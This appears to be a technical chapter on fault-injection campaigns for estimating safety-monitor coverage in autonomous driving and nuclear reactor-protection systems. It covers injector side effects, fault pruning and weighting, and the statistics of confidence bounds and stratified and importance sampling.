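The researchers applied DriveFI to three simulated drives with Apollo. Each drive had 2,400 frames and 41 types of fault, which gave 295,200 candidates in total. Simulating the candidates for one drive would have taken 615 days. DriveFI selected 561 faults in less than four hours. Simulating those took about 54 more hours, and 460 of them (82%) caused a hazard. A separate baseline of 5,000 random injections took several weeks and caused no hazards.

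If the 460 hazards were the only ones, about 1 candidate in 640 was dangerous, which makes the random result less surprising. At that rate, 5,000 random draws from the same list would produce only about eight hazards. That would be far too few for a useful estimate of mitigation coverage, and with no hazards, coverage cannot be calculated. The actual baseline was not a sample from that list, because it also included bit flips and NVIDIA's software.

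Moradi, Oakes and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Fault Parameter Space Using Reinforcement Learning-based Fault Injection*, let a program learn by trial and error which faults are dangerous. In a simulated car with adaptive cruise control, the program chose when a speed sensor would get stuck and at what value. Its reward rose as the car went faster and came closer to the vehicle ahead, and fell as time passed. In 100 simulations, it found 19 critical faults, while random injection found 3.

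The random figure averages only two experiments, and the comparison leaves out the manual work of designing and tuning the search. Moradi and colleagues also warn that finding no dangerous fault does not prove that none exists, because a badly designed reward can misdirect the search.

These tools search for damage to the car or to the network's output. Engineers who want to find a monitor's weaknesses should search for hazards that occur with no alarm before the deadline. Otherwise, most of the search time may go to faults that are dangerous but easy for the monitor to catch.

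### Why the share of guided faults caught is not coverage

The share of faults a monitor catches after a guided search depends on which faults the search found, so it can differ from the monitor's coverage in service. Suppose 90% of the hazards in service come from missed objects and 10% from wrong throttle commands, and the monitor catches 99% of the missed objects and 40% of the wrong throttle commands. Its coverage in service is 93%. If a search finds 80% wrong throttle commands and 20% missed objects, the monitor catches only 52% of the faults. If another search finds 95% missed objects and 5% wrong throttle commands, the same monitor catches 96%.

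DriveFI's selection was very uneven. Its 460 hazards came from 68 of the 7,200 frames, and 95% of them were accidents involving a pedestrian. It never selected 56% of the fault types. The researchers had also limited some corrupted values to double or half the correct one, because the driving software might have detected larger errors. Leaving out easily detected faults makes sense in a search for weaknesses, but it would make a monitor's coverage look too low. The 82% measures how often DriveFI's hazard predictions were right, not coverage.

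A guided search is useful for finding faults that a monitor misses, so that engineers can fix the monitor. They can keep those faults as tests for later versions, but a monitor that catches them all does not necessarily have 100% coverage. Engineers have to estimate coverage from a separate random sample of faults.

Jha and colleagues suggest combining the methods by using guided search to find the critical scenes and then injecting random faults only in those scenes. This produces more hazards per run. The resulting coverage applies only to those scenes, so engineers need to know how often such scenes occur before they can use it to calculate an accident rate.

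### Building the fault list

A hazard analysis shows which faults could matter, and field data show which ones happen. A team can combine them as follows:

1. **List the hazards and the commands that would cause them.** A car may hit the vehicle ahead because of too much throttle, too little braking, or braking that comes too late.
2. **Trace each command back through the stack.** Late braking could come from a pedestrian missing from the object list, which could come from a frozen camera frame, a flipped weight or a bug in the tracking code.
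3. **Add faults from the field.** Bug trackers, incident reports, hardware error logs and sensor repair records contain faults that nobody thought of in the analysis. They also give a rough idea of how often each type occurs.
4. **Specify each injection.** Besides the details that another team would need to repeat it, name the monitor that should respond and its deadline.
5. **Compare the injected errors with real ones.** Past bugs show how much data an error usually corrupts, how long it lasts and whether the component signals it.
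6. **Separate the random sample from the guided faults.** Draw the random sample before looking at any results. Cases that an engineer or a language model invents belong with the guided faults, because nobody knows how likely each one was to be chosen. Someone should also check that an invented fault can really occur.
7. **Write down what the list leaves out.** For each omission, give the reason and say whether it probably makes the coverage figure too high or too low.

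The list of omissions should include assumptions about the hardware and the driving scenes. Chen and colleagues, for example, left out faults in the processor's control logic because it takes up only a small part of the chip, and faults in memory because they assumed error correction handles them. If the deployed computer lacks error correction, the campaign has missed memory faults that could affect it.

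No vehicle followed the car in Jha and colleagues' scenarios. This matters little in a search for frontal collisions, but a test of an emergency-braking monitor in the same scenarios would miss any rear-end collisions that the monitor's false alarms cause.

Ordinary mistakes by the network also belong on the list of omissions unless the team tests them separately. Deleting a pedestrian from the object list imitates the result of such a mistake but does not show which pedestrians the network will miss or whether the monitor's own sensor would have trouble with the same ones.

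## Injecting faults into the software that will be deployed

Once engineers have a fault list, they must choose where to insert the faults. They can edit the source code, flip bits in a running processor, or put the chip under a radiation source. The choice limits which faults they can imitate and determines how much the injection disturbs the monitor they want to measure.

### Where to insert a fault

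| Place | Control over the fault | Disturbance | Cost | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Exact line, but little control over the moment | A rebuild may move other code and data | Low | Hardware faults; libraries without source code |
| Compiler's intermediate code | Exact operation and moment | Added code slows the program and changes its layout | Low | Instructions that the compiler adds later |
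| Final binary, through an added routine | Exact instruction, register or address | The routine takes processor time and changes the system software | Moderate | Parts of the chip that software cannot access |
| Debug port | Exact register or address, and moment | From negligible to tens of milliseconds per fault | Moderate, if the vendor cooperates | State that the port does not expose |
| Simulated processor | Complete and repeatable | None in simulated time | Computing time and an accurate model | Whatever the model leaves out, often real timing |
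| Hardware in the loop | Good for sensor signals and messages | Little, if the test bench keeps up | High | Values inside the chip, without a second injector |
| Radiation beam | Almost none | No added code | Very high | Software bugs; a chosen fault on demand |

Compilers translate source code into intermediate code, simplify it, and then turn it into instructions for a particular processor. Injecting faults into the intermediate code is convenient because engineers can trace each operation back to a line of source code, and the same tool works for many processors. However, the last step adds instructions that aren't in the intermediate code, such as those that copy a value to memory when the processor runs out of registers. The injector cannot corrupt these instructions, and it may corrupt operations that the compiler later merges or deletes. Crash counts are especially doubtful, because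 corrupted addresses cause many crashes and the compiler finalizes much of the address arithmetic in the last step. Engineers who inject at this level should repeat a random sample of the injections on the final binary, and compare crashes, silent data corruption and alarms separately.

A debug port is a connection on a chip that lets developers halt the program and change the contents of its registers and memory. A simulated processor gives the same access without the hardware and is easy to run many times. The Virginia engineers behind the NRC methodology ran about 28,000 injections on a simulated processor, more than on their two real platforms combined. But the simulated program had no error detection, so those runs didn't show how many faults a monitor would catch.

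In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real controller runs on its real computer while a simulator supplies the sensor signals and receives the commands. Engineers can corrupt the signals before they reach the controller, or add a debug port to access the values inside it.

Radiation causes the most realistic hardware faults. Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015) point out in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* that engineers cannot choose where or when the particles strike. Engineers therefore cannot repeat a fault that the monitor missed, which makes it hard to find out why the monitor missed it.

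### What exists only in the final build

Suppose an output checker calculates the steering angle twice and raises an alarm if the results differ. As written in the source code, the checker catches a fault in either calculation. But an optimising compiler may delete one calculation because the two are identical, and the deployed checker would then compare a number with itself and miss the fault.

The network can change too, because engineers often convert its trained weights from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers to make it faster. In a 32-bit weight, a flipped exponent bit can produce an enormous value, which a sensible range check catches. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so a flipped bit causes a much smaller error, which a range check is more likely to miss. Measuring the range check's coverage before the conversion would therefore probably overstate its coverage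 in the deployed software.

Detection time depends on the final build and on how busy the computer is. One of the two platforms in the NRC programme runs its self-tests at the lowest priority, when no more urgent task needs the processor. On a lightly loaded test computer, these self-tests would find errors sooner than in service.

The build also determines where each variable sits in memory, and the build tools can write a map file that lists every variable's address. The Virginia engineers used these files to create their fault lists, so that they could trace a strange result back to a specific variable, such as the stored limit for coolant flow. A new build may move the variables, and if engineers reuse the old addresses, some faults will land in unused memory and others in the wrong variable.

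Even the final software can behave differently on a test bench with less hardware than the plant. The second NRC platform had two chassis instead of the four that a plant would use, and three of the four protection channels shared one chassis, so a single fault could affect all three at once. When the engineers injected a fault into each chassis, the platform tolerated the second fault every time, but they judged the results invalid because the channels in a real plant are separate.

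### An injector that set off the watchdog

Both platforms were commercial products of the kind nuclear plants use for reactor protection. The engineers programmed them to compare coolant flow and pressure with safe limits and to shut the reactor down when at least two of four channels signaled for a shutdown. A plant simulation supplied the sensor signals. In the tests of processor and memory faults, the simulation began a loss-of-coolant accident, and the engineers then injected a fault into one channel. The monitors under test were the platforms' own self-tests, comparisons and watchdogs.

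On the first platform, the engineers had few ways to inject faults. The input and output boards had what looked like test ports, but the vendor would not share the details. The vendor also withheld the operating system information that a software injector needed. The processor boards dated from the mid-1990s and had no built-in debugger. The engineers were left with an in-circuit emulator, which takes the processor's place on the board and can halt the program to change a value. Nobody injected faults inside the input and output boards, so the results do not cover faults there.

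The engineers wanted to halt the program just before it used a value, corrupt the value, and let the program continue. This was the most useful kind of injection, but the emulator was too slow for it. Many halts lasted so long that they triggered the watchdog and invalidated the runs. In the 22 runs that worked, the platform detected 21 errors. When the engineers corrupted the same variable without choosing the moment, only 5 of 12 injections led to a detected error.

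An automatic count could easily have recorded the watchdog alarms as detections. The injector's delay would then have raised the measured coverage, regardless of how the watchdog responded to the faults themselves.

Injectors can also hide faults. Suppose a planner sometimes reads the list of perceived objects a few milliseconds before the perception software has finished updating it. If the injector halts the planner for ten milliseconds, the update finishes first and the bug disappears. Many chips also freeze their internal watchdog timer while a debugger halts the processor, so the watchdog may miss a delay that it would catch on the road.

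### Checking the injector with a null fault

Engineers can test for these effects by injecting a null fault. The injector goes through its whole routine, in which it halts the program, reads the value and lets the program continue, but it writes the same value back. If the injector flips the bits marked in a mask, engineers set the mask to all zeros.

They should then compare these runs with golden runs on the untouched system. Any extra alarms, or systematic changes in the outputs or in the time each program cycle takes, come from the injector. The null faults need to occur at the same places and times as the faults in the real campaign, because a halt during a busy cycle may trigger a watchdog when the same halt during an idle cycle would not.

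If null faults cause alarms, subtracting those alarms from the detections does not reliably correct the count, because the injector's delay may combine with a real fault to cause an alarm that neither would cause alone. Making the injector faster is the better remedy.

The timing measurements need a clock outside the system under test. On the second NRC platform, timestamps in the error log put about eight seconds between the first detection of a fault and the shutdown of the faulty processor. The engineers had not seen such a delay in the laboratory, so they stopped relying on the log for timing and sampled the platform's status signals every millisecond with their own equipment.

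### What the reactor-protection campaigns measured

For the second platform, the engineers built an injector that worked through the processor's debug port. The NRC reports that it was several orders of magnitude faster than the emulator. The speed mattered because this platform runs three processors in step and compares their results, so it tolerates much less delay than the first platform.

| Platform and location of the fault | Faults injected | No effect | Missed |
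|---|---|---|---|
| First, processor registers | 5,743 | 1,730 (30%) | 0 |
| First, main memory | 5,274 | 1,975 (37%) | 0 |
| First, memory shared with the communication module | 1,470 | 622 (42%) | 0 |
| Second, processor registers | about 370 | 4 (1%) | 0 |
| Second, global variables in memory | about 1,200 | 103 (8–9%) | 0 |
| Second, variables of individual software functions | 8,883 | 665 (7%) | 0 |

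With no misses, the raw coverage is 100%, but a safety calculation should not use that figure. For the first platform's main memory, the engineers counted one detected fault as missed, which gives 99.97%. For the second platform, they calculated lower bounds of 99.95% for the protection software and 99.85% for the operating system. They warned that the figures demonstrate the method and do not assess the products.

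The no-effect runs are the weak point in these results. The engineers ended each run after 12 seconds on the first platform and 30 seconds on the second, and had no time to check whether the remaining faults were harmless or only slow to appear. In the worst case, where every no-effect run contained an undetected error, coverage would be 63% for the first platform's main memory and 93% for the 8,883 faults on the second platform. Many of the faults in those runs surely did nothing.

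The NRC methodology suggests repeating each run in which the fault shows no effect, using increasingly long observation windows of up to 30 minutes. A fault that still shows no effect counts as potentially dangerous until someone works out why.

The detection times give another reason to do this. On the first platform, 88% of the detected memory faults produced an alarm within about 1.6 seconds, but under 10% took around ten seconds. Runs lasted only 12 seconds, so if an alarm had come slightly later, the fault would have been counted as having no effect. Faults in the same variable could appear in both groups, so the delay did not depend only on the variable. The engineers suspected that the scheduling of the self-tests caused it. They could not check whether the platform had switched off its outputs in time during the slow cases, because they had forgotten to record this and had already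 taken the equipment apart.

On the second platform, most detections took between 30 and 50 milliseconds. The two sets of times are not directly comparable, since those from the first platform include the delay before an error message reached the log.

The table omits one unresolved result from the first platform. The engineers corrupted messages between its processors 700 times. Short disturbances often went unreported, probably because the platform successfully resent the message. But in two cases the disturbance lasted longer than the platform's 50-millisecond control cycle, and the log still contained no error.

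The second platform also had 29 crashes, in which a processor would not restart after a run. Most seem to have been a side effect of the campaign. The platform counts its faults and will not restart once the count passes a limit, so the engineers had to pull out the circuit board to reset the counter. In service, a processor would be unlikely to have hundreds of faults in a few days. Engineers who inject faults one after another should check what the system carries over between runs.

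Injecting faults on real hardware is slow. A batch of 200 memory faults on the second platform took about 17 hours, or five minutes per fault. The NRC programme's final report also advises outside assessors to set aside a quarter of the project's effort for technical work with the vendor.

### Pruning equivalent faults

Each fault takes five minutes to test, so runs in which the fault has no effect waste a lot of time. With purely random injection, they can make up as much as 90% of a campaign. The second platform had far fewer because the engineers mostly injected faults at the moment the program used the value. Pruning avoids more unnecessary runs by working out in advance which faults must have the same outcome and testing only one fault from each such group.

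Schirmeier and colleagues show why this matters. A program that runs for one second on a one-gigahertz processor and uses one megabyte of memory has about 8.4 × 10^15 possible single-bit faults, one for each bit at each processor cycle. Testing them all would take 266 million years of processor time. (They consider only one fault per run, because at the error rates measured in real memory chips, two independent flips in the same second are vanishingly rare.)

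The usual method relies on the fact that a flipped bit in memory does nothing until the program reads it:

1. Run the program once without faults and record every read and write in memory.
2. For each bit, divide the run into intervals that begin and end at a read or write.
3. If an interval ends with a write, mark all its faults as having no effect, because the program overwrites the wrong value before using it. The same goes for faults after the last read.
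4. If an interval ends with a read, flip the bit once, just before the read. Every other fault in the interval has the same outcome, because the program reads the same wrong value.

In Schirmeier and colleagues' example, a program uses nine bits of memory for 12 cycles, which gives 108 possible faults. The program writes one byte in cycle 4 and reads it in cycle 11. For each of the byte's eight bits, the seven possible faults between the write and the read are equivalent, so one experiment per bit covers all 56. The other 52 faults have no effect, so eight experiments are enough instead of 108.

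The method assumes that the program runs exactly the same way each time, with the same inputs and interruptions at the same moments. This is easy to arrange on a simulated processor but hard on a real one.

The recording must also include the monitor. A self-test that regularly compares the stored weights with a checksum also reads them, so a fault injected just before the self-test may have a different outcome from one injected just after it. A recording of the controller alone would put both faults in the same interval.

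Equivalent faults also differ in detection time, because a bit flipped at the start of an interval goes unread for longer than one flipped at the end. Step 4 always injects at the end, so it measures the delay from the moment the fault becomes active. Engineers should state this when they compare the delay with a deadline.

### Weighting the results

After pruning, each experiment represents a different number of faults. Suppose one bit of a braking limit stays in memory for 900 cycles before the program reads it, and one bit of a temporary value stays there for 100 cycles. The monitor misses the error in the braking limit and catches the one in the temporary value. Of the 1,000 possible faults, 900 hit the braking limit, so the true coverage is 10%. Counting the two experiments equally would give 50%.

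The correct formula adds up faults instead of experiments:

coverage = (total size of the intervals whose error the monitor caught) / (total size of all intervals that led to an error)

The mistake can be large. Schirmeier and colleagues tested two small programs for the eCos operating system, each with and without a protection scheme that uses checksums and duplicate data. For one unprotected program, the calculated share of all faults that caused no failure was 53.8% without weighting and 87.1% with it. Across the four versions, the unweighted figures were between 9 and 33 percentage points too low.

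Another part of that gap arises because the weighted figures include the faults that pruning had already marked as harmless, while the unweighted ones leave them out. In the example with 108 faults, all eight intervals are the same size, so weighting them makes no difference. If four of the eight experiments end in failure, the unweighted figure is 50%, and the weighted figure is 74% only because it includes the 52 harmless faults. When measuring detection coverage, engineers should leave out the harmless faults but still weight the rest.

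Schirmeier and colleagues also warn against using such percentages to compare two programs, since the programs may have different numbers of possible faults.

### Sampling before pruning

Even after pruning, large programs often leave too many experiments to run, so engineers test a random sample. If they draw it from the pruned list, every interval has the same chance of selection, regardless of size. In the braking example, about half the draws would be the braking limit and half the temporary value. The estimate would settle at 50%, which is wrong, and a larger sample would make it look more precise without correcting it.

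Engineers should instead draw from the full set of faults and then look up which interval each draw belongs to. Of 100 draws, about 90 would fall in the braking limit's interval and ten in the other. The engineers still need only two experiments, but they count the first result 90 times and the second ten times, which gives the correct 10%.

A similar bias can enter without any pruning. The Virginia engineers halted the second platform when the program used a value, but gave no extra weight to values that had been in memory for a long time. They also chose the software functions deliberately, so that each would get its share of faults. Both choices make sense for exercising the fault-handling code. Since the platform missed no faults, weighting would leave the raw 100% unchanged, but the NRC lower bound of 99.95% applies only to the mix of faults they injected. A setting that the program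 reads once an hour would collect far more stray bit flips between reads than a value it refreshes every 50 milliseconds, yet that setting might hardly have been tested.

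## Estimating coverage and its margin of error

A campaign tests a few thousand faults out of a possible 10^15 or more, so the fraction the monitor catches is only an estimate of its coverage. Part of the error comes from random sampling, and a confidence interval bounds that part. Another part arises when engineers inject faults in the wrong proportions or leave some types out, and injecting more faults the same way does not reduce it.

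### The fraction caught and its standard error

Suppose engineers draw n faults independently, each with the probability it has in service. They score a fault 1 if the monitor catches it in time and 0 if it doesn't. The chance of a 1 is the coverage C, so the average score is C. A score of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the average squared score is also C, and the variance of one score is C − C², or C(1 − C). The estimate is the average of all the scores:

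estimated coverage = number caught / n

On average this equals C. The variances of independent scores add up to nC(1 − C), and dividing the total by n divides its variance by n²:

variance of the estimate = C(1 − C) / n

The square root of this is the standard error. When there are plenty of both catches and misses, about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. If the monitor catches 850 of 1,000 hazardous errors, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000) = 0.0113, and the margin of error is 2.2 percentage points. The "about 2 percentage points" in the claim template comes from this calculation.

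Here n is 1,000, the number of errors in the denominator, although the engineers had to inject 10,000 faults to get them. In a pruned campaign, n is the number of random draws, not the number of experiments.

*Statistical Fault Injection* describes how to choose the number of faults from a desired margin and confidence level. With the formula above, a margin of e at 95% confidence needs about 1.96² × C(1 − C) / e² draws. For an expected coverage of 99% and a margin of one percentage point, that is only about 380 draws, but the miss rate could then be anywhere between roughly 0 and 2%, which is too imprecise for calculating an accident rate. At high coverage, the relative standard error of the miss rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of misses. Delta-4 had 18 failures in 4,019 errors, so the relative standard error of its miss rate is about 24%. Engineers who want an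 accident rate should therefore plan the number of draws to produce a target number of misses.

The formula also requires independent draws. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes how to test a learned controller that the buyer can only query. Each simulated run starts from a freshly drawn state with new sensor and actuator noise, and the simulator is reset between runs so that nothing carries over. Fault injections need the same independence. If engineers inject 20 faults into each of 50 drives, faults in the same drive share its traffic and weather. With a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes in the same drive, the 1,000 injections give only as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 208, independent ones. Repeated runs of one fault are not independent draws from the fault space either.

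### Exact intervals near 100%

The 1.96 rule is unreliable near 100% coverage because it assumes the estimate follows a bell curve. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, and the small number of misses makes the distribution lopsided. If the monitor catches all 1,000 errors, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports the same problem when language models answer every question in a small test correctly. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the bell curve contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

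The NRC methodology also uses the normal approximation. It says the approximation requires many experiments and fairly low coverage, and that most fault injection studies meet these conditions. The second condition is hard to reconcile with the programme's own platforms, which missed almost no faults.

The usual remedy is the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its lower end is the coverage at which catching this many errors or more would have a probability of only 2.5%. Its upper end is the coverage at which catching this many or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives both ends as quantiles of the beta distribution, which most statistics software can calculate. For x errors caught out of n:

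lower end = 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

upper end = 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

If a monitor catches 998 of 1,000 errors, the exact interval for its coverage runs from 99.28% to 99.98%. The bell-curve approximation gives 99.52% to 100.08%, so its upper limit is impossible and its lower limit is too high. At the exact lower limit, the monitor misses 0.72% of errors, 1.5 times the 0.48% at the bell curve's lower limit. The two methods converge as the number of misses grows. Assuming independent draws, the exact interval for Delta-4's 18 failures is 99.29% to 99.73%, and the bell-curve interval is 99.35% to 99.76%.

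A safety claim usually needs only the lower limit. Engineers can then put the whole 5% chance of error on that side, which raises the lower limit for two misses in 1,000 from 99.28% to 99.37%. They should make this choice before seeing the results.

Statisticians disagree about whether to use the exact interval. Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary and prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that is much more reliable than the bell curve. GS and colleagues choose the exact interval because it contains the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level, for any sample size and any true failure rate. Their argument is stronger for monitors, because Bowyer and colleagues averaged over true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, whereas a monitor worth deploying has a rate near the top of that range. With no misses in 1,000, the one-sided Wilson limit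 at 95% confidence is 99.73%, but the exact calculation supports that figure with only 93% confidence. The difference is small, but the exact limit is no harder to calculate.

### How many injections without a miss

When the monitor misses nothing, the exact limit reduces to a short formula. A monitor with coverage C catches n independent errors in a row with probability C^n. If that probability is 5% or less, a clean result is good evidence that the coverage is higher than C. Setting C^n equal to 1 − confidence and solving for n gives:

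n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(C)

To show with 95% confidence that coverage C is at least 0.999, engineers need ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2, rounded up to 2,995 errors, without a miss. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives the same number for showing that a detector of AI-written text raises false alerts on fewer than one in 1,000 human-written documents.

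| Coverage to demonstrate | Errors without a miss, 95% confidence | Errors without a miss, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At 95% confidence, the number of errors needed, n, is roughly three divided by the miss rate, so each extra nine of coverage, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes ten times as many errors. Demonstrating 99.9% coverage takes about 3,000 hazardous errors, or 30,000 injections if only one in ten leads to such an error. At nine minutes per simulated drive, as with Apollo, one computer would need 187 days to run them.

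The NRC methodology gives a rule of thumb that requires far fewer experiments. The minimum number is ten to the power of the number of nines in the coverage, so a coverage of 99.9% needs 1,000. But a monitor with a coverage of exactly 99.9% would catch 1,000 errors in a row with probability 0.999^1,000, or 37%, so a clean run gives only about 63% confidence that coverage is at least 99.9%. The table just above the rule contradicts it, since it lists a coverage of 99.77% for 1,000 clean experiments at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence the figure is 99.70%. The rule may have arisen because a 99.9% monitor misses one error in 1,000 on average.

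In the reactor-protection campaigns, the monitors caught all 4,013 register faults that had an effect on the first platform and all of the roughly 366 that had an effect on the second. Raw coverage is 100% on both, but at 95% confidence the same formula gives a lower limit of 99.93% for the first and 99.2% for the second. These limits assume that the faults were drawn at random and that the runs with no effect were harmless, and the campaigns did not establish either assumption.

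A monitor needs coverage considerably above the target to have a good chance of passing. A monitor with 99.9% coverage has a 5% chance of catching all 2,995 errors, and one with 99.99% coverage has only a 74% chance. Engineers can plan for this by allowing one miss, which raises the number of errors needed to show 99.9% coverage to 4,742.

The team must set the number of errors and the allowed misses in advance. A team that plans for 2,995 errors, finds a miss and then continues to 4,742 has given itself two chances to pass, so its real confidence is below 95%. As *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* notes, stopping rules that depend on the results need a sequential calculation. If the team repairs the monitor after a miss, it must restart the count from zero, because the earlier catches were made by the old version.

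The 95% confidence level means that, over many campaigns, at least 95% of the limits calculated this way would be below the true coverage. It doesn't mean that this monitor has a 95% chance of exceeding 99.9% coverage, a claim that would need a Bayesian calculation.

### When the injected mix differs from the real one

Few campaigns draw faults with exactly the frequencies they have in service. The frequencies may be unknown, or the team may reuse old test cases, which often follow a different distribution, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) observes. When engineers know nothing about the frequencies, they commonly make every fault equally likely to be drawn.

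The resulting bias has a simple form. Let y(f) be 1 if the monitor catches fault f and 0 if it misses it. Let p(f) be the fault's share of all faults in service and q(f) its share in the campaign. The true coverage is the sum of p(f)y(f) over all faults, while the campaign measures the sum of q(f)y(f). Now define the ratio r(f) = p(f)/q(f), which is above 1 for faults that the campaign under-represents. Averaged over the injected faults, r is 1 and the product of y and r is the true coverage. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so here it is the true coverage minus the measured one:

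true coverage = measured coverage + covariance of y and r

The measured figure is too low if the monitor is better at catching the faults that the campaign under-represents (positive covariance), and too high if it is worse at catching them (negative covariance).

Consider a monitor that faces three classes of fault:

| Fault class | Share of faults in service | Coverage | Misses per 10,000 faults in service |
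|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 70% | 0.995 | 35 |
| Sensor | 25% | 0.96 | 100 |
| Timing | 5% | 0.80 | 100 |

The true coverage is 0.70 × 0.995 + 0.25 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.9765. Injecting equal numbers of faults from each class and pooling the results would give the plain average, 0.918. The covariance is +0.058, and the predicted number of accidents would be about three and a half times the true number. If the coverages for memory and timing faults were swapped, the estimate would still be 0.918, but the true coverage would be 0.850.

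The NRC methodology suggests that giving every fault an equal chance usually underestimates coverage, because designers work hardest on the faults they see most often. It presents this as a practical expectation and reports finding no study that had checked it. The distance checker from the section on choosing faults rejects more than half of random bit flips but accepts a bug that adds ten metres, so testing it with random flips would overestimate its coverage if such bugs are common in service.

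### Weighting by the wrong frequencies

Engineers often divide the driving conditions into classes too and measure coverage in each. When they combine the results, the right weight for each class is its share of the controller's failures, because coverage is conditional on a failure. They often weight by how frequently each condition occurs instead, which *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) shows is a mistake.

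For example, suppose a car spends 90% of its time on motorways, where the monitor's coverage is 99%, and 10% in towns, where it is 80%. Weighting by driving time gives 97.1%. But if the controller fails nine times as often per hour in towns, half of all failures happen there, and the true coverage is 89.5%, so the monitor misses more than three times as many failures as we would expect from the first figure. If the controller failed more often per hour on motorways, the error would go the other way, so weighting by driving time doesn't give a safe bound.

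Popov and Strigini also show that a new mix of faults or inputs could in principle move coverage to any value between 0 and 1. They consider the extremes unlikely, but point out that experimenters rarely offer an argument about how far their figure could shift. Such an argument exists for radiation tests. A stronger beam with the same mix of particles, striking the same parts of the chip, makes faults more frequent without changing their proportions. The measured coverage should therefore hold in service unless a second fault arrives before the monitor has dealt with the first. Engineers can use the fault rate and the response time to check for this.

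### Stratified sampling

When engineers know the shares of the classes, they can inject as many faults as they like from each and correct the proportions afterwards. This is stratified sampling. With w as a class's share of faults in service, c as its measured coverage and n as the number of errors from that class:

estimated coverage = sum of w × c over the classes

variance = sum of w² × c(1 − c) / n over the classes

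With 1,000 errors from each class in the table, the variance is (0.49 × 0.004975 + 0.0625 × 0.0384 + 0.0025 × 0.16) / 1,000 = 0.0000052. The standard error is 0.0023, and the 95% margin around 0.9765 is about 0.0045. Drawing all 3,000 errors at random from the service mix would raise the standard error to 0.0028. The sample would also include only about 150 timing faults, too few to learn much about the class the monitor catches least often.

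The most efficient plan makes each class's n proportional to w√(c(1 − c)), which assigns more errors to common classes and those with uncertain outcomes. Here that means 1,251 memory, 1,242 sensor and 507 timing errors. This only lowers the standard error to 0.0022, so using equal numbers for each class is nearly as good.

The gains are larger when classes differ more. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) uses stratified sampling to estimate an image classifier's failure rate, meaning how often a flipped bit changes its answer. The same statistics apply to a monitor's coverage. The damage from flipping a bit depends on the number it belongs to, so for each layer and bit position, *TreeFI* divides the numbers into ranges within which the flip causes a similar change. It predicts how risky each range is, allocates injections with the rule above, and weights the results by how often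 each range occurs in fault-free runs.

On ResNet8, a small network, the researchers could check the estimates by injecting all 9.4 million faults in the test. Their method was more accurate than an earlier statistical method and needed 34,934 injections instead of 740,354. On a larger network, the two methods' estimates differed, but they matched once the researchers applied the new method's weighting to the earlier method's results. The weighting had therefore caused the difference, while the new method needed fewer injections because of how it allocated them.

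Such an allocation depends on predictions made before the campaign. When Bires and colleagues made their predictions too decisive, ranges with a predicted risk near 0 or 1 received hardly any injections, and the error exceeded their 1% target in most settings. Engineers should keep a minimum number of injections in every class, including those they expect the monitor to handle perfectly.

A class with no misses causes another problem, because c(1 − c) is then zero and the class adds nothing to the variance. Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999), in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*, examined when the bell curve is valid for stratified campaigns and developed confidence limits that don't rely on it. Only one of the three versions they considered was practical to compute, and it was often the most cautious.

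A simpler approach is to calculate an exact lower limit for each class and combine the limits using the class shares. Each of the three limits needs 98.3% confidence for all of them to hold together with 95% confidence. *Available Guardrails* (2026) applies this correction to classes of predictions. Demonstrating 99.9% coverage in each class then takes 4,093 errors per class without a miss, instead of the 2,995 needed at 95% confidence.

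### Uncertain shares

The shares are usually estimates as well. Suppose the 70%, 25% and 5% come from 200 faults recorded in the field, of which 140 were memory faults, 50 sensor faults and 10 timing faults. With m recorded faults, the uncertainty in the shares adds this to the variance:

extra variance = (sum of w × c² − (sum of w × c)²) / m

In the example, this is (0.95542 − 0.95355) / 200 = 0.0000093, almost twice the variance from the injections. The standard error rises from 0.0023 to 0.0038 and the 95% margin from 0.0045 to about 0.0075. Even an unlimited number of injections would leave a standard error of 0.0031, so the team would do better to collect more field data.

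Without field data, engineers can at least try other plausible shares for each fault type. Raising timing faults from 5% to 10% and lowering memory faults to 65% reduces coverage only slightly, from 0.9765 to 0.9668, but increases the number of missed faults by 41%.

### Importance sampling

When misses are very rare, random injection wastes most of its runs on faults that the monitor catches. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, describe the same difficulty in estimating rare failures by simulation. Importance sampling deliberately draws more of the suspicious faults and uses the ratio r = p/q to correct for it:

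estimated miss rate = (sum of r over the missed faults) / n

Suppose one group makes up 0.1% of faults in service, and the monitor misses half of them but catches every other fault. The true miss rate is 0.05%, so 1,000 ordinary draws would contain 0.5 misses on average. If engineers instead take half of the 1,000 draws from this group, the ratio of its share in service to its share of the draws is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. About 250 of the draws are misses, and the estimated miss rate is 250 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.05%, with a standard error of 0.003 percentage points. Ordinary sampling would need about 670,000 draws to match that standard error.

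The method works badly when engineers suspect the wrong faults. Every draw from outside the suspected group has a ratio of about 2, so a single miss there adds 0.2 percentage points and makes the estimate five times as large. *Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* (2021) warns that a poor choice of distribution can make the variance larger than in ordinary sampling. The calculated standard error may not reveal this, because it stays small until such a miss turns up.

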